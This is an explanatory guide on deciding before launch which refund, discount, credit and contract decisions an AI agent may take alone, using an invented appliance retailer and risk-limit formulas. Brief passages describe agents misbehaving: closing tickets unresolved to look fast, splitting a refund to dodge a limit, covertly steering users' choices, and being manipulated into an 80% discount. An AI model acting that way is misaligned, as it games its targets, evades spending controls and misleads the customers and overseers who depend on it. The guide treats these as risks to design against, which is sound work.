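# Deciding in advance which business decisions an AI system may not make alone: discounts, refunds, credit and contractual commitments

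## What a never list is and why it is written before launch

Businesses now use AI systems to answer customers, grant discounts, pay refunds, assess credit applications and state the terms of a sale. A never list, written and agreed before such a system goes live, sets out the decisions it may not make without a person and the actions it may not take at all. The business delegates other decisions to the system, usually up to an amount or under a condition called the system's delegated limit. For example, an online appliance retailer's system might refund cheap items without approval and send expensive or disputed claims to the refunds manager, but be barred from changing the bank account a refund goes to.

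"Never list" is an informal name, and the same idea has several others. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which is about the developers of the most advanced AI models, uses "non-delegable decisions" for those a company reserves for human authorization, and finds it unclear which decisions these developers have committed to reserve. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for firms, asks for a written authorization that sorts a system's actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. Insurance Thought Leadership's *What Decision Rights Should AI Have?*, written for insurers, uses "Delegate, Augment, or Reserve". Other writers speak of restricted actions or delegated authority.

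### Two senses of "never"

The word covers two different rules. A reserved decision is one that the system may prepare but only a named person may take. At the retailer, the system could collect a credit application, check it for gaps and draft a recommendation, but a credit officer would decide. MIT CISR, a research centre on information systems, describes this kind of arrangement at the telecoms company One NZ. An AI agent there analyses network data and recommends how to manage power use, but people make the decision because it involves trade-offs.

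A prohibited action is one that the system may not take even with a person's approval. Deleting the record of a complaint would be a natural candidate. A manager with a good reason to delete such a record can do it without using the system, under their own name.

A reserved decision needs a reviewer who has time and the facts of the case, while a prohibited action needs only a system that cannot perform it. If the retailer treats a prohibited action as a reserved decision, a tired reviewer will eventually approve it. The opposite mistake means that nobody can approve a customer's fair but unusual claim. The World Economic Forum's "conditional" category does not identify which decisions are reserved, because its checkpoints can be fixed rules in software, while a reserved decision always involves a person.

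### Three kinds of system

A never list may govern quite different software, and the damage each kind can do to a customer or an account differs too.

A fixed-rule engine follows rules that people wrote out in full, such as refunding the price if the customer returned the item within 30 days and the warehouse has scanned it. It can pay or refuse to pay, but it can only produce outcomes that its programmers wrote into it. It typically fails because a rule is badly written, and the error then affects every customer who meets that rule's conditions. The World Economic Forum classes fully scripted workflows like this as automation and reserves the word "agent" for software whose steps are not fixed in advance.

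*De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) uses a bank loan to explain how a scoring model works. Developers run a learning algorithm on the transactions of past customers who did and did not repay. The algorithm finds patterns associated with repayment, and the resulting model estimates the probability that a new applicant will repay, based on their history. The bank's system then grants or declines the loan based on that probability and any other relevant considerations. The score can harm someone only when the business ties it to an outcome, such as an automatic decline below some threshold. Because the rules come from data, managers and auditors may be unable to read or challenge them.

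An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses steps and uses tools. A tool is a connection to another program, and a tool call is the agent's request for that program to do something, such as pay a refund. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, notes that there is no consensus on what defines an agent, but that agents commonly do some independent planning and take some action, over several steps, towards a goal set by a user. IMDA distinguishes the actions an agent may take, which depend mainly on its tools, from its autonomy, which is how far it decides when and how to act. A never list mostly restricts the actions.

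If the retailer's agent can only read order records, the worst it can do is misinform people. Even that can cost the business money. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline had to compensate a passenger for what its chatbot had told him about fares. If the agent can also use the payment system, it can send money out. ITWeb, a South African technology publication, points out that someone can still step in after a wrong recommendation, but a wrong action may already have changed the customer's account or committed the business to an expense.

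One request may pass through three systems. The retailer's agent could take a customer's application for instalments in conversation, call a scoring model, and pass the score to a rule engine that opens the account. So it makes sense to tie each entry on the never list to a decision, such as "decline credit", rather than to a piece of software.

### Limits on employees, and where the comparison fails

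Firms and public bodies have long kept delegation-of-authority schedules, which set out who may commit the organisation to what. The University of Edinburgh's schedule covers who can commit the university to spending within approved budgets. Great Plains College's *Delegation of Authority* (2024) sets limits by job title, allowing accounting clerks and custodians to spend up to $1,000 per transaction and student advisers up to $5,000. It also limits each of them to $5,000 a month in card charges. This monthly limit is an aggregate cap, which restricts the total of many decisions over a period, whatever the size of each. Without it, a clerk could run up a large monthly total through repeated transactions under $1,000.

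Larger firms set rules for much more than spending. In NeuGroup's *Spend authorization limits for CFOs and CEOs*, a member of its finance network describes a policy with more than a dozen sections, including rules on who may open bank accounts, move cash and issue debt.

A never list resembles the list of decisions that a board reserves for itself. The UK Corporate Governance Code, as quoted in the Chartered Governance Institute's *Matters reserved for the board*, calls for a formal schedule of matters that only the board decides. Under the National Audit Office's *Schedule of matters reserved* (2024), the board may not delegate these matters even to its own committees. A committee may consider some of them first, but the whole board makes the final decision. Similarly, a never list lets the AI system prepare a decision but requires a person to make it.

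Adding a line for the AI system to the existing schedule is not enough, because such schedules are short only because employees fill in the rest. Caetano and colleagues describe the normal flow of authority, in which the board sets strategy, management turns it into rules, and front-line staff follow the rules and use discretion in situations the rules don't cover. A custodian with a $1,000 limit knows without being told that it does not cover a television for his own living room. Caetano and colleagues argue that putting an automated system in the front line removes this discretion and common sense. They wrote in 2022, before language-model agents were in wide use, and an agent does interpret situations that its instructions do not cover, but it may not do so as the business would wish. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to resolve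 tickets quickly and closes them unresolved.

In *Accountable partial understanding*, a paper on software security, Dykstra (2026) responds to the objection that organisations have always delegated to people whose minds they cannot inspect. He argues that delegation to people comes with mechanisms that institutions took centuries to build and that software lacks. He names four, each with a counterpart in the retailer's refund queue.

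An AI agent works fast enough to repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. Suppose it handles 600 refund requests a day, one in twenty concerns a used appliance, and it misreads the returns policy and treats those appliances as unused. It would make 30 wrong payments a day, or about 900 by the time someone in finance looks at the month's figures. A clerk with the same misunderstanding would handle a fraction of the cases, and a colleague might well notice the mistake in conversation.

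Outsiders can also steer an agent. Manipulating an employee takes some skill and carries some risk, but anyone who can influence an agent's inputs, through a typed message or a document it retrieves, can try to change how it interprets the situation. A customer can rephrase the same demand as often as they like without penalty. In one case, a shop's chatbot ended up offering 80% off.

People say "I don't know", hedge, and take the odd case to a supervisor. Dykstra writes that current AI systems produce fluent text in nearly the same tone whether or not they have a sound basis for it, and that the confidence they express is a weak guide to their reliability. A rule such as "refer the case if unsure" is therefore much less effective with an AI agent than with a new member of staff.

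Finally, employees are responsible for their actions by default, and an employer can question and discipline them. Lift Schools, an English group of schools, warns its staff that splitting an invoice to stay under a threshold may lead to disciplinary proceedings. The warning works because people care about their jobs. It wouldn't deter an agent from splitting one large refund into four small ones, so the limit has to be built into the payment system or a policy engine, a program outside the model that blocks the payment. ITWeb likewise notes that telling an agent to respect a spending limit offers little protection if the payment system lets it go over.

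Dykstra does not claim that delegating to people is safe, and any auditor could give examples where it was not. Comparing the AI system with employees is still a good way to find items for the list, but it is a poor guide to how much can be left off.

### The case for deciding before launch

A schedule for employees rests on the principle that people cannot grant more authority than they have. KnowledgeLeader's sample *Expenditure Approval Authorization Policy*, for example, lets the president or chief financial officer approve exceptions, but only within their own authority. IMDA applies the same principle to software, saying that a person should not be able to give an agent permissions greater than their own. It follows that an agent should not be able to grant itself permissions.

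ITWeb considers the objective "resolve customer complaints quickly". Resolving a complaint could mean explaining the policy, replacing the item or refunding the price, and the objective does not establish whether speed or fraud prevention takes priority when they conflict. If the business launches without a never list, the agent still has to choose, and whatever it does most often becomes, in effect, a refund policy that nobody at the company chose.

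A limit that people set in advance, away from any particular case, is less exposed to the agent's influence than decisions staff make case by case, when the agent supplies the facts and frames the options. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. On that view, a system that proposes the options can gain real authority even while managers still sign off on decisions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites a trial in which AI agents were covertly assigned to favour one option, and the people using them chose it 86% of the time.

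Deciding in advance does not mean approving every action in advance. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) observes that institutions already delegate by approving rules, and gives the idea a formal shape, the "delegation envelope". An action lies inside the envelope if it meets four conditions: semantic, evidentiary, procedural and institutional. For a refund these might be that the customer is in fact asking for one, that the order and return records support it, that the required checks are complete, and that the amount is within the system's authority. Inside the envelope the system acts, at the edge it asks, and outside it escalates or abstains. Since software often has to infer whether the conditions hold, a second version puts a probability on them and allows action $a$ only if

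$$\Pr[\text{all four conditions hold}] \ge \alpha(R(a)),$$

where $R(a)$ measures how serious the action is and the threshold $\alpha$ never falls as seriousness rises. A retailer might ask for 0.90 on a kettle and 0.99 on a fridge. The scheme is tidy, but the probability has to come from somewhere, and if it comes from the model's own expressed confidence, Dykstra's warning applies in full. Some entries are better as flat rules.

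The other argument is that limits are easier to agree on before anything has gone wrong. Deloitte notes that questions of responsibility may surface only after a failure, and that they are harder to answer if the business never decided where it required review or who could intervene. In ITWeb's example, an agent paid a refund outside the return window for an item that never came back. The person who configured the agent, the team that connected it to the payment system and the manager who approved its use could each be answerable. They can discuss this calmly before launch, but after a mistake each has a stake in the answer, and a limit set then is likely to fit the last incident better than the next one. Rhythms, a software vendor, says in an unverified account that it gave refunds their own threshold only after a $4,200 mistake, although the exercise took a single afternoon.

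Deloitte and ITWeb offer reasoning and anecdote, and neither compares businesses that set limits first with businesses that did not. The argument from design is stronger, because some limits are set by not building something. IMDA recommends setting boundaries at the planning stage, for instance by restricting which tools an agent can reach. It is easier to leave out a connection to the payment system than to remove one that the refunds team has come to depend on.

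### The case against

Limits set before launch rest on guesses, because the retailer has no record yet of how often its system errs, or on what. Caetano and colleagues describe the measurement of AI risk as immature and prone to error, and add that organisations have incentives to underestimate that risk, so an early limit may be too loose as easily as too tight. IMDA accepts that a business cannot anticipate every risk of an agent, and recommends releasing agents gradually and monitoring them continuously.

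Early limits can also block useful work. If the retailer reserved every refund for a person and each review took four minutes, 600 requests a day would take 40 hours of staff time, or five people doing little else. IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent work impractical at scale. Such oversight may not improve safety either. The World Economic Forum warns that frequent checkpoints can turn into routine approvals once the volume exceeds what people can carefully review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats this as a trade-off familiar from the economics of delegation, in which giving the agent wider powers reduces reviewing but increases losses from actions that go wrong. A business has to decide how much of each to accept, and before launch it has only partial information to go on.

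A subtler objection is that the written rules a firm would use to draw up its list may not describe how the firm works. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) gives an invented example in which a company sets up an agent to approve discount requests according to its documented roles. The person everyone relies on for these decisions has no formal authority, so the agent follows policy but not the company's actual practice. Many people who have worked in sales will recognise the situation.

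These objections are much stronger against exact figures than against categories. A company can decide without three months of error data that the agent may not redirect refunds to a new bank account, or that a person must make certain credit decisions. The usual advice on setting figures already takes the objections into account. ITWeb and the World Economic Forum both recommend starting with narrow authority and widening it as evidence comes in, and the executives in PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval* also tie software's authority to evidence that it can handle the decisions.

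Starting with a low limit also makes a mistake easier to notice. When a limit is too low, cases pile up for the refunds manager, who will complain, whereas overpayments under a limit that is too high can go unnoticed, and the retailer may have to ask customers to give the money back. But a low limit also hurts customers, who might wait a week for a refund on a broken fridge.

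## Listing the decisions and sorting them

A business can reserve a decision only if it knows the system can make it. The first step is therefore to create a decision register, a table with one row for each decision the system could make, whether or not anyone wants it to. The never list is made up of the rows the business marks as reserved or prohibited.

We can use the invented appliance retailer from the earlier examples again here. It sells everything from £20 kettles to £2,000 range cookers and lets customers pay in instalments on its own credit. Clerks handle ordinary refunds, a refunds manager handles disputed ones, and a credit officer decides who gets credit. The retailer plans to have an AI agent receive customers' requests before any of these staff do.

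### Tracing what the system can do

Someone has to go through the agent's tools and write down every operation each one permits, including those the project team didn't think of. A connection the retailer sets up for refunds may also let the agent issue store credit or send money to a different card. Baylor University's *Governing Agentic AI* (2026), a checklist for business leaders, includes the question of whether an agent's access covers only its own project or everything its owner can see. If the agent runs under the refunds manager's login, it has all her permissions, and the register needs a row for each one. A login with fewer permissions would be better.

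Listing decisions tool by tool doesn't work for an agent that operates a computer through the screen, as a person does. According to version 1.0 of IMDA's framework, such an agent can do anything a person can do with a computer and a browser. Its register has to start from the accounts it can log into and what those accounts allow.

A list of tools also misses refusals, because the agent can turn down a refund just by writing a sentence, without calling a tool. So the retailer should also read a few hundred old customer conversations and list the kinds of statement its clerks make, such as delivery dates, what a guarantee covers, or whether a credit application is likely to succeed. Any kind of statement that a customer might rely on gets its own row. There is a precedent in the *DAO 02/26 letter* (2026) from HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, which explains when government departments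 need the Treasury's consent to spend. Its examples of commitments include some that involve no payment, such as announcing a policy or entering settlement negotiations without a mandate, because these can make it harder for ministers to say no later. Similarly, a clerk who writes "we'll sort out a refund for you" can make it harder for the refunds manager to refuse one.

Each row then records who the decision affects, the largest amount at stake, who decides today, and what happens if the decision is wrong. The amount needs some care. HM Treasury has departments count the whole-life cost of a project, and use the upper figure where the final spend is open. By that method, a free five-year guarantee on a washing machine costs whatever repairs the retailer may have to pay for. A £30 discount code that anyone can reuse has no obvious maximum: if a customer posts it on a bargain forum and 400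 people use it, it costs £12,000. (The retailer would do better to make the code single-use than to argue about how to classify it.)

The last column should cover manipulation as well as accidental errors. Baylor University suggests asking what the worst outcome would be if someone compromised the agent today, and whether the business could accept it. Refunds sent to the wrong place by accident are probably rare, but an attacker who could change the destination might collect a whole day's refunds.

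### Finding the unwritten practice

The column for who decides today is the hardest to fill in accurately, because front-line staff use their own judgment where the rules don't cover a case, and over time this becomes habits that nobody writes down. Suppose the retailer's policy allows refunds for 30 days, but the clerks also give them on day 33 if the courier was late, and waive the return charge on anything too heavy to carry. One clerk always checks with the manager before refunding a customer who has returned three coffee machines since Christmas.

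The retailer has to find these habits before it sorts anything, or the agent will enforce a policy that nobody has been following. Say 30 of the 600 daily requests are late, and the clerks pay 20 of them. If the agent refuses all 30, 20 customers a day lose money they would have received the week before, or 600 a month, even though nobody at the company decided to toughen the policy. The habits that protect the retailer disappear too, so the agent approves the fourth coffee machine without questioning it.

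Interviews alone won't uncover all of this, because staff may not volunteer exceptions they aren't supposed to make. A more reliable method is to compare several months of refund decisions with the written policy, pick out every payment the policy didn't allow and every refusal it didn't require, and ask the clerks about those cases. People who know the refunds desk should do the comparison. Caetano and colleagues warn that developers may not know the business, and that managers may not be used to stating what they want as precisely as an AI system needs.

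A long-standing practice isn't necessarily a good one. The same report notes ample evidence of bias and inconsistency in human decisions, and says that an organisation may not know how good its own decisions are unless it has a way to measure them. The retailer may find that its goodwill refunds go mainly to the customers who complain the loudest. For each exception, it has to choose whether to write it into the policy, leave it to a person's judgement or stop making it. Until it has chosen, a person should decide such cases. HM Treasury similarly regards spending that departs from a published or internal policy as likely to be contentious, and so outside any delegation, unless the policy clearly allows discretion.

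### Six tests for each row

**Size.** Delegation schedules for employees rely heavily on amounts, and the Treasury also sets its limits by amount. But it excludes novel, contentious or repercussive spending from delegation "irrespective of size". Repercussive spending, in the Treasury's sense, sets a precedent or creates expectations elsewhere. A £15 goodwill payment could be repercussive for the retailer if the customer posts the conversation online and fifty other people ask for the same.

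**Reversibility.** IMDA lists payments and sent messages among the irreversible actions for which a business might require human approval. Taken literally, this would mean a person had to approve every refund and every reply. IMDA probably doesn't intend this, since it also describes requiring approval only for payments above a set amount. It is more useful to ask how much money or effort it would take the retailer or the customer to put things back as they were.

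**Legal effect on a person.** Some decisions, such as declining credit, cancelling an order or altering a guarantee, change what a customer owes or is entitled to. The law also imposes specific duties for credit decisions.

**How soon an error shows.** If the agent refuses a valid claim, the customer will often complain, but other errors may never be discovered. If the retailer declines a credit applicant who would have repaid, she buys her fridge somewhere else, and the retailer's records don't show the mistake.

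**Whether errors repeat together.** An agent that misreads a policy does so in every similar case, and the mistake can spread to other agents. In an example from IMDA, one agent invents a stock figure and others order too much or too little because of it. A rough way to compare rows is

$$\text{loss} \approx \text{amount per error} \times \text{errors per day} \times \text{days until someone notices}.$$

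If the agent wrongly waives an £8 delivery charge on 40 orders a day and the finance team notices after 30 days, the retailer has lost £9,600, whereas one wrong refund on its most expensive cooker costs £2,000.

One way to sort the decisions is by whether the customer can contest them. A customer can contest a decision only if she knows about it and can reach someone with the power to change it. For example, a customer who never hears of a discount that others received can't object to missing it.

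### Assigning the four classes

A decision can be free, free within a delegated limit, reserved or prohibited. Sorting is easiest if it starts with the most restrictive class. An action is prohibited if the agent never has a good reason to perform it and a person can do it some other way when necessary. A decision is reserved if it goes against someone's legal position, departs from policy, or could do harm that a later payment wouldn't repair. Where the harm depends mainly on the amount or the number of cases, a delegated limit will usually contain it, often with a cap on the total. The figures depend on how much risk the board will accept. All other decisions are free.

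Scoring each test from one to five and adding up the results can let a low amount cancel out a permanent harm. HM Treasury's guidance on delegated authority instead requires formal approval, before any commitment, for a transaction that fails even one of the agreed criteria. The retailer can apply the same principle to cases that nobody foresaw, and treat any decision that matches no row of the register as reserved.

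The agent shouldn't judge whether a case matches. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), warns that a language model exposed to the same untrusted content as the request could be manipulated into rating the request low-risk. AWS recommends that fixed logic decide the final rating. It also suggests a baseline in which an agent reads data freely, makes minor changes with one reviewer's approval, and needs stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. This looks too strict for customer service, where almost everything useful is a payment or a message, but AWS leaves the details to each business's risk policy.

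### When the tests conflict

Even a small decision may be impossible to undo. The retailer's clerks often tell customers to throw away a broken toaster because the postage would cost more than the toaster is worth. The retailer can't get the toaster back, but it loses at most about £25, so a limit on the item's price is enough. Deleting a customer's photos of her dented fridge is just as final and costs nothing, but the photos may be her only evidence if she disputes a refusal. The retailer should prohibit the deletion, even though any limit based on cost would allow it.

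A decision can also involve a large sum but be easy to reverse. If the agent holds a £2,000 order on suspicion of card fraud, a clerk can release it the next morning with little harm done. The agent could place such a hold by itself for up to 24 hours, after which a person has to decide.

Paying a refund and refusing one belong in different classes because the losses fall on different people. A wrong payment on a kettle costs the retailer £20, while a wrong refusal costs the customer £20 and the retailer nothing. If the register counted only the retailer's losses, the agent would be free to refuse anyone. If the agent handles 600 requests a day and proposes to refuse one in ten, a person who spends four minutes on each proposed refusal can check all 60 in four hours. Reviewing every request would take 40 hours.

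### Fixed rules and case-by-case judgement

For many rows the retailer can choose between a fixed rule, such as "no refund after 30 days", and a standard, such as "refund late returns when it is reasonable". The legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed this choice for the law. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to work out their content in advance, while standards tend to cost more to apply, because someone has to work out their content in each case. It follows that rules suit situations that come up often. If $W$ is the time it takes to write the instruction and $A$ the time it takes to apply it to one case, a rule saves time once the number of cases $n$ satisfies

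$$n > \frac{W_{\text{rule}} - W_{\text{standard}}}{A_{\text{standard}} - A_{\text{rule}}}.$$

Suppose a good rule on late returns takes the retailer 60 hours to write and almost no time to apply, while a standard takes four hours to write and four minutes per case to apply. After 840 cases, the rule has taken less time overall. With 30 late requests a day, the retailer reaches that point in four weeks. For a type of claim that arrives twice a month, it would take 35 years, so the retailer should let a person use judgement.

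This arithmetic is based on people doing the judging. A language model can apply "when it is reasonable" in seconds and for very little money, so much of the saving from a rule disappears. The better argument for rules is then Kaplow's other one, that people are more likely to follow a command if they can easily work out what it means for them. A customer can count 30 days before she pays to post back a microwave. Finance can check whether the agent followed the rule by comparing two dates, but someone would have to reread the conversation to check whether a decision was "reasonable". And if software outside the model compares the dates, no customer can change the result by arguing with the agent.

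Rules can also be too broad or too narrow, and "never refund after 30 days" is both. It blocks refunds for a customer who reported a fault on day 12 but waited until day 34 for the courier, and for one who spent the month in hospital. It doesn't block a refund for a customer who cooks for a large party on a new range and returns it on day 29. It is also unclear whether the 30 days run from the order or the delivery, and whether "never" binds only the agent or the whole company.

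Much of this comes from the rule being too simple, not from its being a rule. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes how detailed a command is from when someone settles its content, and a business can settle a detailed command in advance too. The retailer might write: "The agent may not pay a refund if the customer first asked for it more than 30 days after the delivery date in the courier's record. It passes the request to the refunds manager." The customer with the slow courier now gets her money automatically. The one who was in hospital still misses the deadline, but she has to wait for a person's decision instead of being refused by a machine. A crude rule is much easier to defend when it only settles who decides. The new rule still doesn't catch the party cook, so the retailer would need a separate condition on used appliances.

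If the refunds manager always approves a certain kind of late return, she can turn that judgement into a rule. Similarly, HM Treasury can approve in advance any spending that meets detailed and objective criteria, and then check a sample, even where a statute requires its consent. AWS describes an equivalent for agents, in which a reviewer approves a pattern once and later matches go through. It advises against approving a whole type of operation without conditions, so the manager's rule could cover late returns where the courier's record shows a missed collection, but not all late returns.

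### Twelve of the retailer's decisions

| Decision | Who decides today | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report an order's delivery status | Clerk | Free | The agent only reads a record, and an error soon shows |
| Quote the published guarantee word for word | Clerk | Free | The text already binds the retailer |
| Refund an unused item within 30 days to the card that paid | Clerk | Free within a limit | Routine, but errors repeat together, so it also needs an aggregate cap |
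| Tell a customer to throw away a faulty item | Clerk, by unwritten practice | Free within a limit | Final, but the loss is small on cheap items |
| Give one customer a discount | Sales manager | Free within a limit | Small each time, but customers share news of discounts |
| Hold an order on suspicion of card fraud | Finance | Free within a limit (24 hours) | Large sums, but staff can release the order |
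| Refuse a refund | Clerk | Reserved | The customer bears the cost of an error and may not contest it |
| Pay a refund or goodwill sum outside the policy | Refunds manager; clerks by unwritten practice | Reserved | It can set a precedent at any size |
| Approve or decline instalment credit | Credit officer | Reserved | Serious legal effect, and wrongly declined applicants rarely come to light |
| Vary the terms of a guarantee | Nobody has clear authority | Reserved | It can bind the retailer for years |
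| Send a refund to a different account | Finance, after phoning the customer | Prohibited | An obvious target for fraud, and finance can do it without the agent |
| Delete photos attached to a claim | Nobody | Prohibited | The customer may need them as evidence |

The four rows with a limit need more detail before anyone can build them into software. The Treasury's standard terms for a delegation include a clear description of the item, the extent of the authority, any effective dates and arrangements for review, and it requires a review every year. Where two limits apply to the same item, the lower one counts. Baylor University would add a named person who answers for the agent's behaviour. For discounts, the retailer's entry might read: "The agent may issue each customer one single-use code per year, on items in stock, up to the amount finance has set. This authority takes effect on 1 March.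 The sales manager is accountable for the agent's behaviour and reviews this entry each September."

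## Setting the limits from risk appetite

The retailer's entry for discount codes allows each one "up to the amount finance has set", and finance still has to work out that amount. The right limit depends on how much the business is willing to lose and on what, so finance can't find it by studying discounts or refunds alone. It could be £50 for one business and £500 for another. The board decides what losses the business will accept, but boards often express this only in words.

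### From the board's statement to a figure

Risk appetite is the kinds and amount of risk a board is willing to take to reach its aims. The board uses this to set a risk tolerance, the measurable loss or error rate at which a risk becomes unacceptable. Finance can then work out the agent's delegated limit from that tolerance.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, set out a similar sequence for banks and other financial firms in its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013). It starts from a firm's risk capacity, the most risk the firm can take on before it breaches its capital and liquidity requirements or its obligations to customers. Risk appetite has to fit inside that capacity, and numerical limits then divide the appetite among business lines and kinds of risk. The FSB leaves out the term "risk tolerance"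 because writers use it with slightly different meanings. A separate tolerance step is useful for a retailer, though, because directors can say how much they would put up with losing in one bad week of refunds, but few could say whether the agent should stop at £90 or £140.

If the board's statement reads "We have a low appetite for customer harm," nobody could show that a refund limit of £20 or £500 breaks it. The refunds manager could cite it to justify £20, because an AI agent shouldn't handle large sums of customers' money, and the head of sales could cite it to justify £500, because customers suffer while they wait for a person.

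Much of the guidance on AI leaves organisations to set their own thresholds. AI Forum New Zealand's *Align with Organisational Risk Appetite* advises organisations to match their use of AI to the risk they are willing and able to take. It adds that some will need clearer thresholds, but gives no example of one. IMDA asks businesses to judge whether the risk left over after all their controls is tolerable, and leaves the threshold to them. A framework meant for every kind of organisation could hardly set one threshold for all of them. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance with the framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

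The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions on 7 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The requirements on oversight and risk management systems apply a year later, and those on controls over the AI life cycle apply in October 2028. Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed Rules Show MAS Is Ready to End Unchecked AI Growth* reports that, under the earlier proposal, boards would have to understand how AI fits the firm's risk appetite and challenge major decisions about AI. A board will find that difficult if its risk appetite statement contains nothing measurable.

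Lenders are used to stating their risk appetite in numbers. Fair4All Finance's *Good Practice Lending Guide RM01 Credit Risk Appetite* (2024), written for lenders in England and Wales, gives sample statements such as keeping the share of loans a month or more in arrears below 5%, and having no more than 2.5% of loans default within a year. It also includes a flat prohibition on lending to anyone who in the last 12 months has been bankrupt or had county court judgments worth more than £750. A clerk can apply that prohibition to a single applicant, whereas the percentages are tolerances that a lender can check only across many loans.

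The retailer's board could replace its sentence about customer harm with three others:

- Wrong refunds paid by the AI agent should cost no more than £25,000 in any month.
- No single fault should cost more than £10,000.
- No more than one in 200 customers with a valid claim should wait over two working days for the money.

These figures are invented, and a real board would have to debate them. The FSB suggests expressing such measures relative to earnings, capital or liquidity, so £10,000 might be what the retailer earns in a quiet week. The FSB also warns against basing limits strictly on what other firms do or defaulting to regulatory limits. A competitor may set a £200 limit because its system is better or because it can absorb larger losses.

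### A limit for one decision

The limit on a single refund comes from comparing two costs. Let $x$ be the size of the request, $e_s$ the share of requests on which the system pays wrongly, $e_h$ the share on which a wrong payment still gets past a human reviewer, and $c$ the cost of one review. If the agent decides alone, the retailer can expect to lose $e_s x$. If a person reviews the request, the retailer pays for the review and can still expect to lose $e_h x$. So it should send the request to a person when

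$$e_s x > e_h x + c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad x > \frac{c}{e_s - e_h}.$$

With a review cost of £4 and error rates of 4% and 1%, the limit is £4 ÷ 0.03, or about £133. On a £100 microwave, a review would prevent £3 of expected loss and cost £4, so the agent should decide. On a £200 dishwasher it would prevent £6, so a person should. (£4 is high for four minutes of a clerk's time, but about right if the refunds manager does the reviewing and the retailer counts overheads.)

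The error rates are harder to establish than the cost. Suppose the retailer runs the agent on 500 old requests, has an experienced clerk recheck them, and finds 20 wrong payments. That is an error rate of 4%, but with a sample this size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.3% to 5.7%. Even if the 1% for reviewers is exactly right, the limit could be as high as £310 or as low as £85, so £133 is only a rough estimate. The retailer should also measure the reviewers' error rate while they work at their normal speed with a queue waiting, because a careful clerk in a test will make fewer mistakes.

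The formula finds the cheapest limit, but that limit may still allow more in wrong refunds than the board will accept. Suppose 500 of the 600 daily requests are for £133 or less, with an average of £40, and the agent pays them all. It pays out £20,000 a day, of which £800 is wrong. Reviewing all 500 would cost £2,000 and still let £200 of errors through, so using the agent is much cheaper. But £800 a day comes to £24,000 over 30 days, just under the board's maximum of £25,000. If the maximum were £15,000, finance would have to get the error rate down to 2.5% or lower the agent's limit. A lower limit would cost more in reviews than it saved in refunds, but the board is entitled to pay extra for a smaller risk.

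### When errors grow with size, or waiting does harm

The formula assumes that the agent is as reliable with a cooker as with a kettle. That seems unlikely. Large appliances come with installation charges and collection dates, and a dishonest customer has more to gain from them. Suppose the system's error rate starts at 4% on the cheapest items and rises by one percentage point for every £50. The condition for sending a request to a person becomes

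$$x\,(0.03 + 0.0002x) > 4,$$

and the limit drops from £133 to about £85. An average taken over the whole catalogue would hide this, since most refunds are for small items. The retailer should measure errors separately for each price band before it relies on any single rate.

Delay has the opposite effect. If a review makes the customer wait two days and the retailer values that harm at £5, each review costs £9 in total and the limit rises to £300. A flat £5 is crude, though, because a family without a fridge suffers more than someone without a toaster. If the harm is instead 1% of the price, the limit is £4 ÷ 0.02, or £200. At 3% of the price there is no limit, and under the formula the agent would refund even a £2,000 cooker without review to spare the customer a wait. But the retailer could shorten the wait by hiring another reviewer, which would usually be better than raising the limit.

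| Change to the example | New limit |
|---|---|
| None (£4 review, error rates of 4% and 1%) | £133 |
| Review costs £2 | £67 |
| Each error also takes £20 of staff time to put right | £113 |
| Retailer recovers half of every wrong payment | £267 |
| System's error rate falls to 2% | £400 |
| Reviewers' error rate rises to 3% | £400 |

The last row gives the agent more authority when the reviewers get worse. This seems perverse, but the arithmetic is correct because reviews that catch almost nothing are hardly worth paying for. A retailer in this position should still look at why its reviewers miss so much before it raises the agent's limit.

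### One fault, many payments

The formula also does not account for whether errors are scattered or come all at once. Suppose two agents each handle 500 small refunds a day and pay an average of 4% of them wrongly. The first makes about 20 mistakes a day, usually between 11 and 29, and rarely loses more than £1,200 in a day. The second makes no mistakes for 24 days, but on the 25th a faulty update causes it to pay every request wrongly, and it loses £20,000. Both agents get the same £133 limit because their average error rates are the same, but the second agent's loss is twice the £10,000 that the board tolerates from a single fault.

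Errors that share a cause in this way are correlated. The FSB tells firms to allow for the correlated or compounding effect of risks when they set limits. Lenders call this concentration risk. In Fair4All Finance's example, a lender has made most of its loans to employees of one local company, which then closes or moves away. Each loan may have looked sound when the lender made it. The retailer's refunds similarly depend on one model and one set of instructions.

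At 600 requests a day, spread evenly, 25 arrive each hour. A flaw that makes every payment wrong and goes unnoticed for six hours affects 150 requests, so a rough upper bound on the loss is 150 × £133, or about £20,000. The loss would be £6,000 if those requests kept to the usual £40 average, but customers who discover that the agent will pay any claim under £133 will start asking for just under that amount. A busy afternoon could also bring twice as many requests.

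The retailer could reduce its exposure from £20,000 to the board's £10,000 in a few ways. It could lower the limit on each refund to £66, but people would then have to review every refund between £66 and £133, and each of those reviews would cost more than it saved. It could try to detect flaws within three hours, but that is hard to promise when a flaw begins on a Saturday night. Or it could cap the total the agent pays out over a period, which would leave the limit on each refund unchanged and affect nobody on a normal day.

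Finance shouldn't simply copy the board's £10,000 into a daily cap. The agent properly pays out £20,000 on an ordinary day, so such a cap would stop it at about noon. The cap has to reflect how long a flaw can run before someone notices:

$$\text{hourly cap} \times \text{hours until someone notices} \le \text{tolerated loss per incident}.$$

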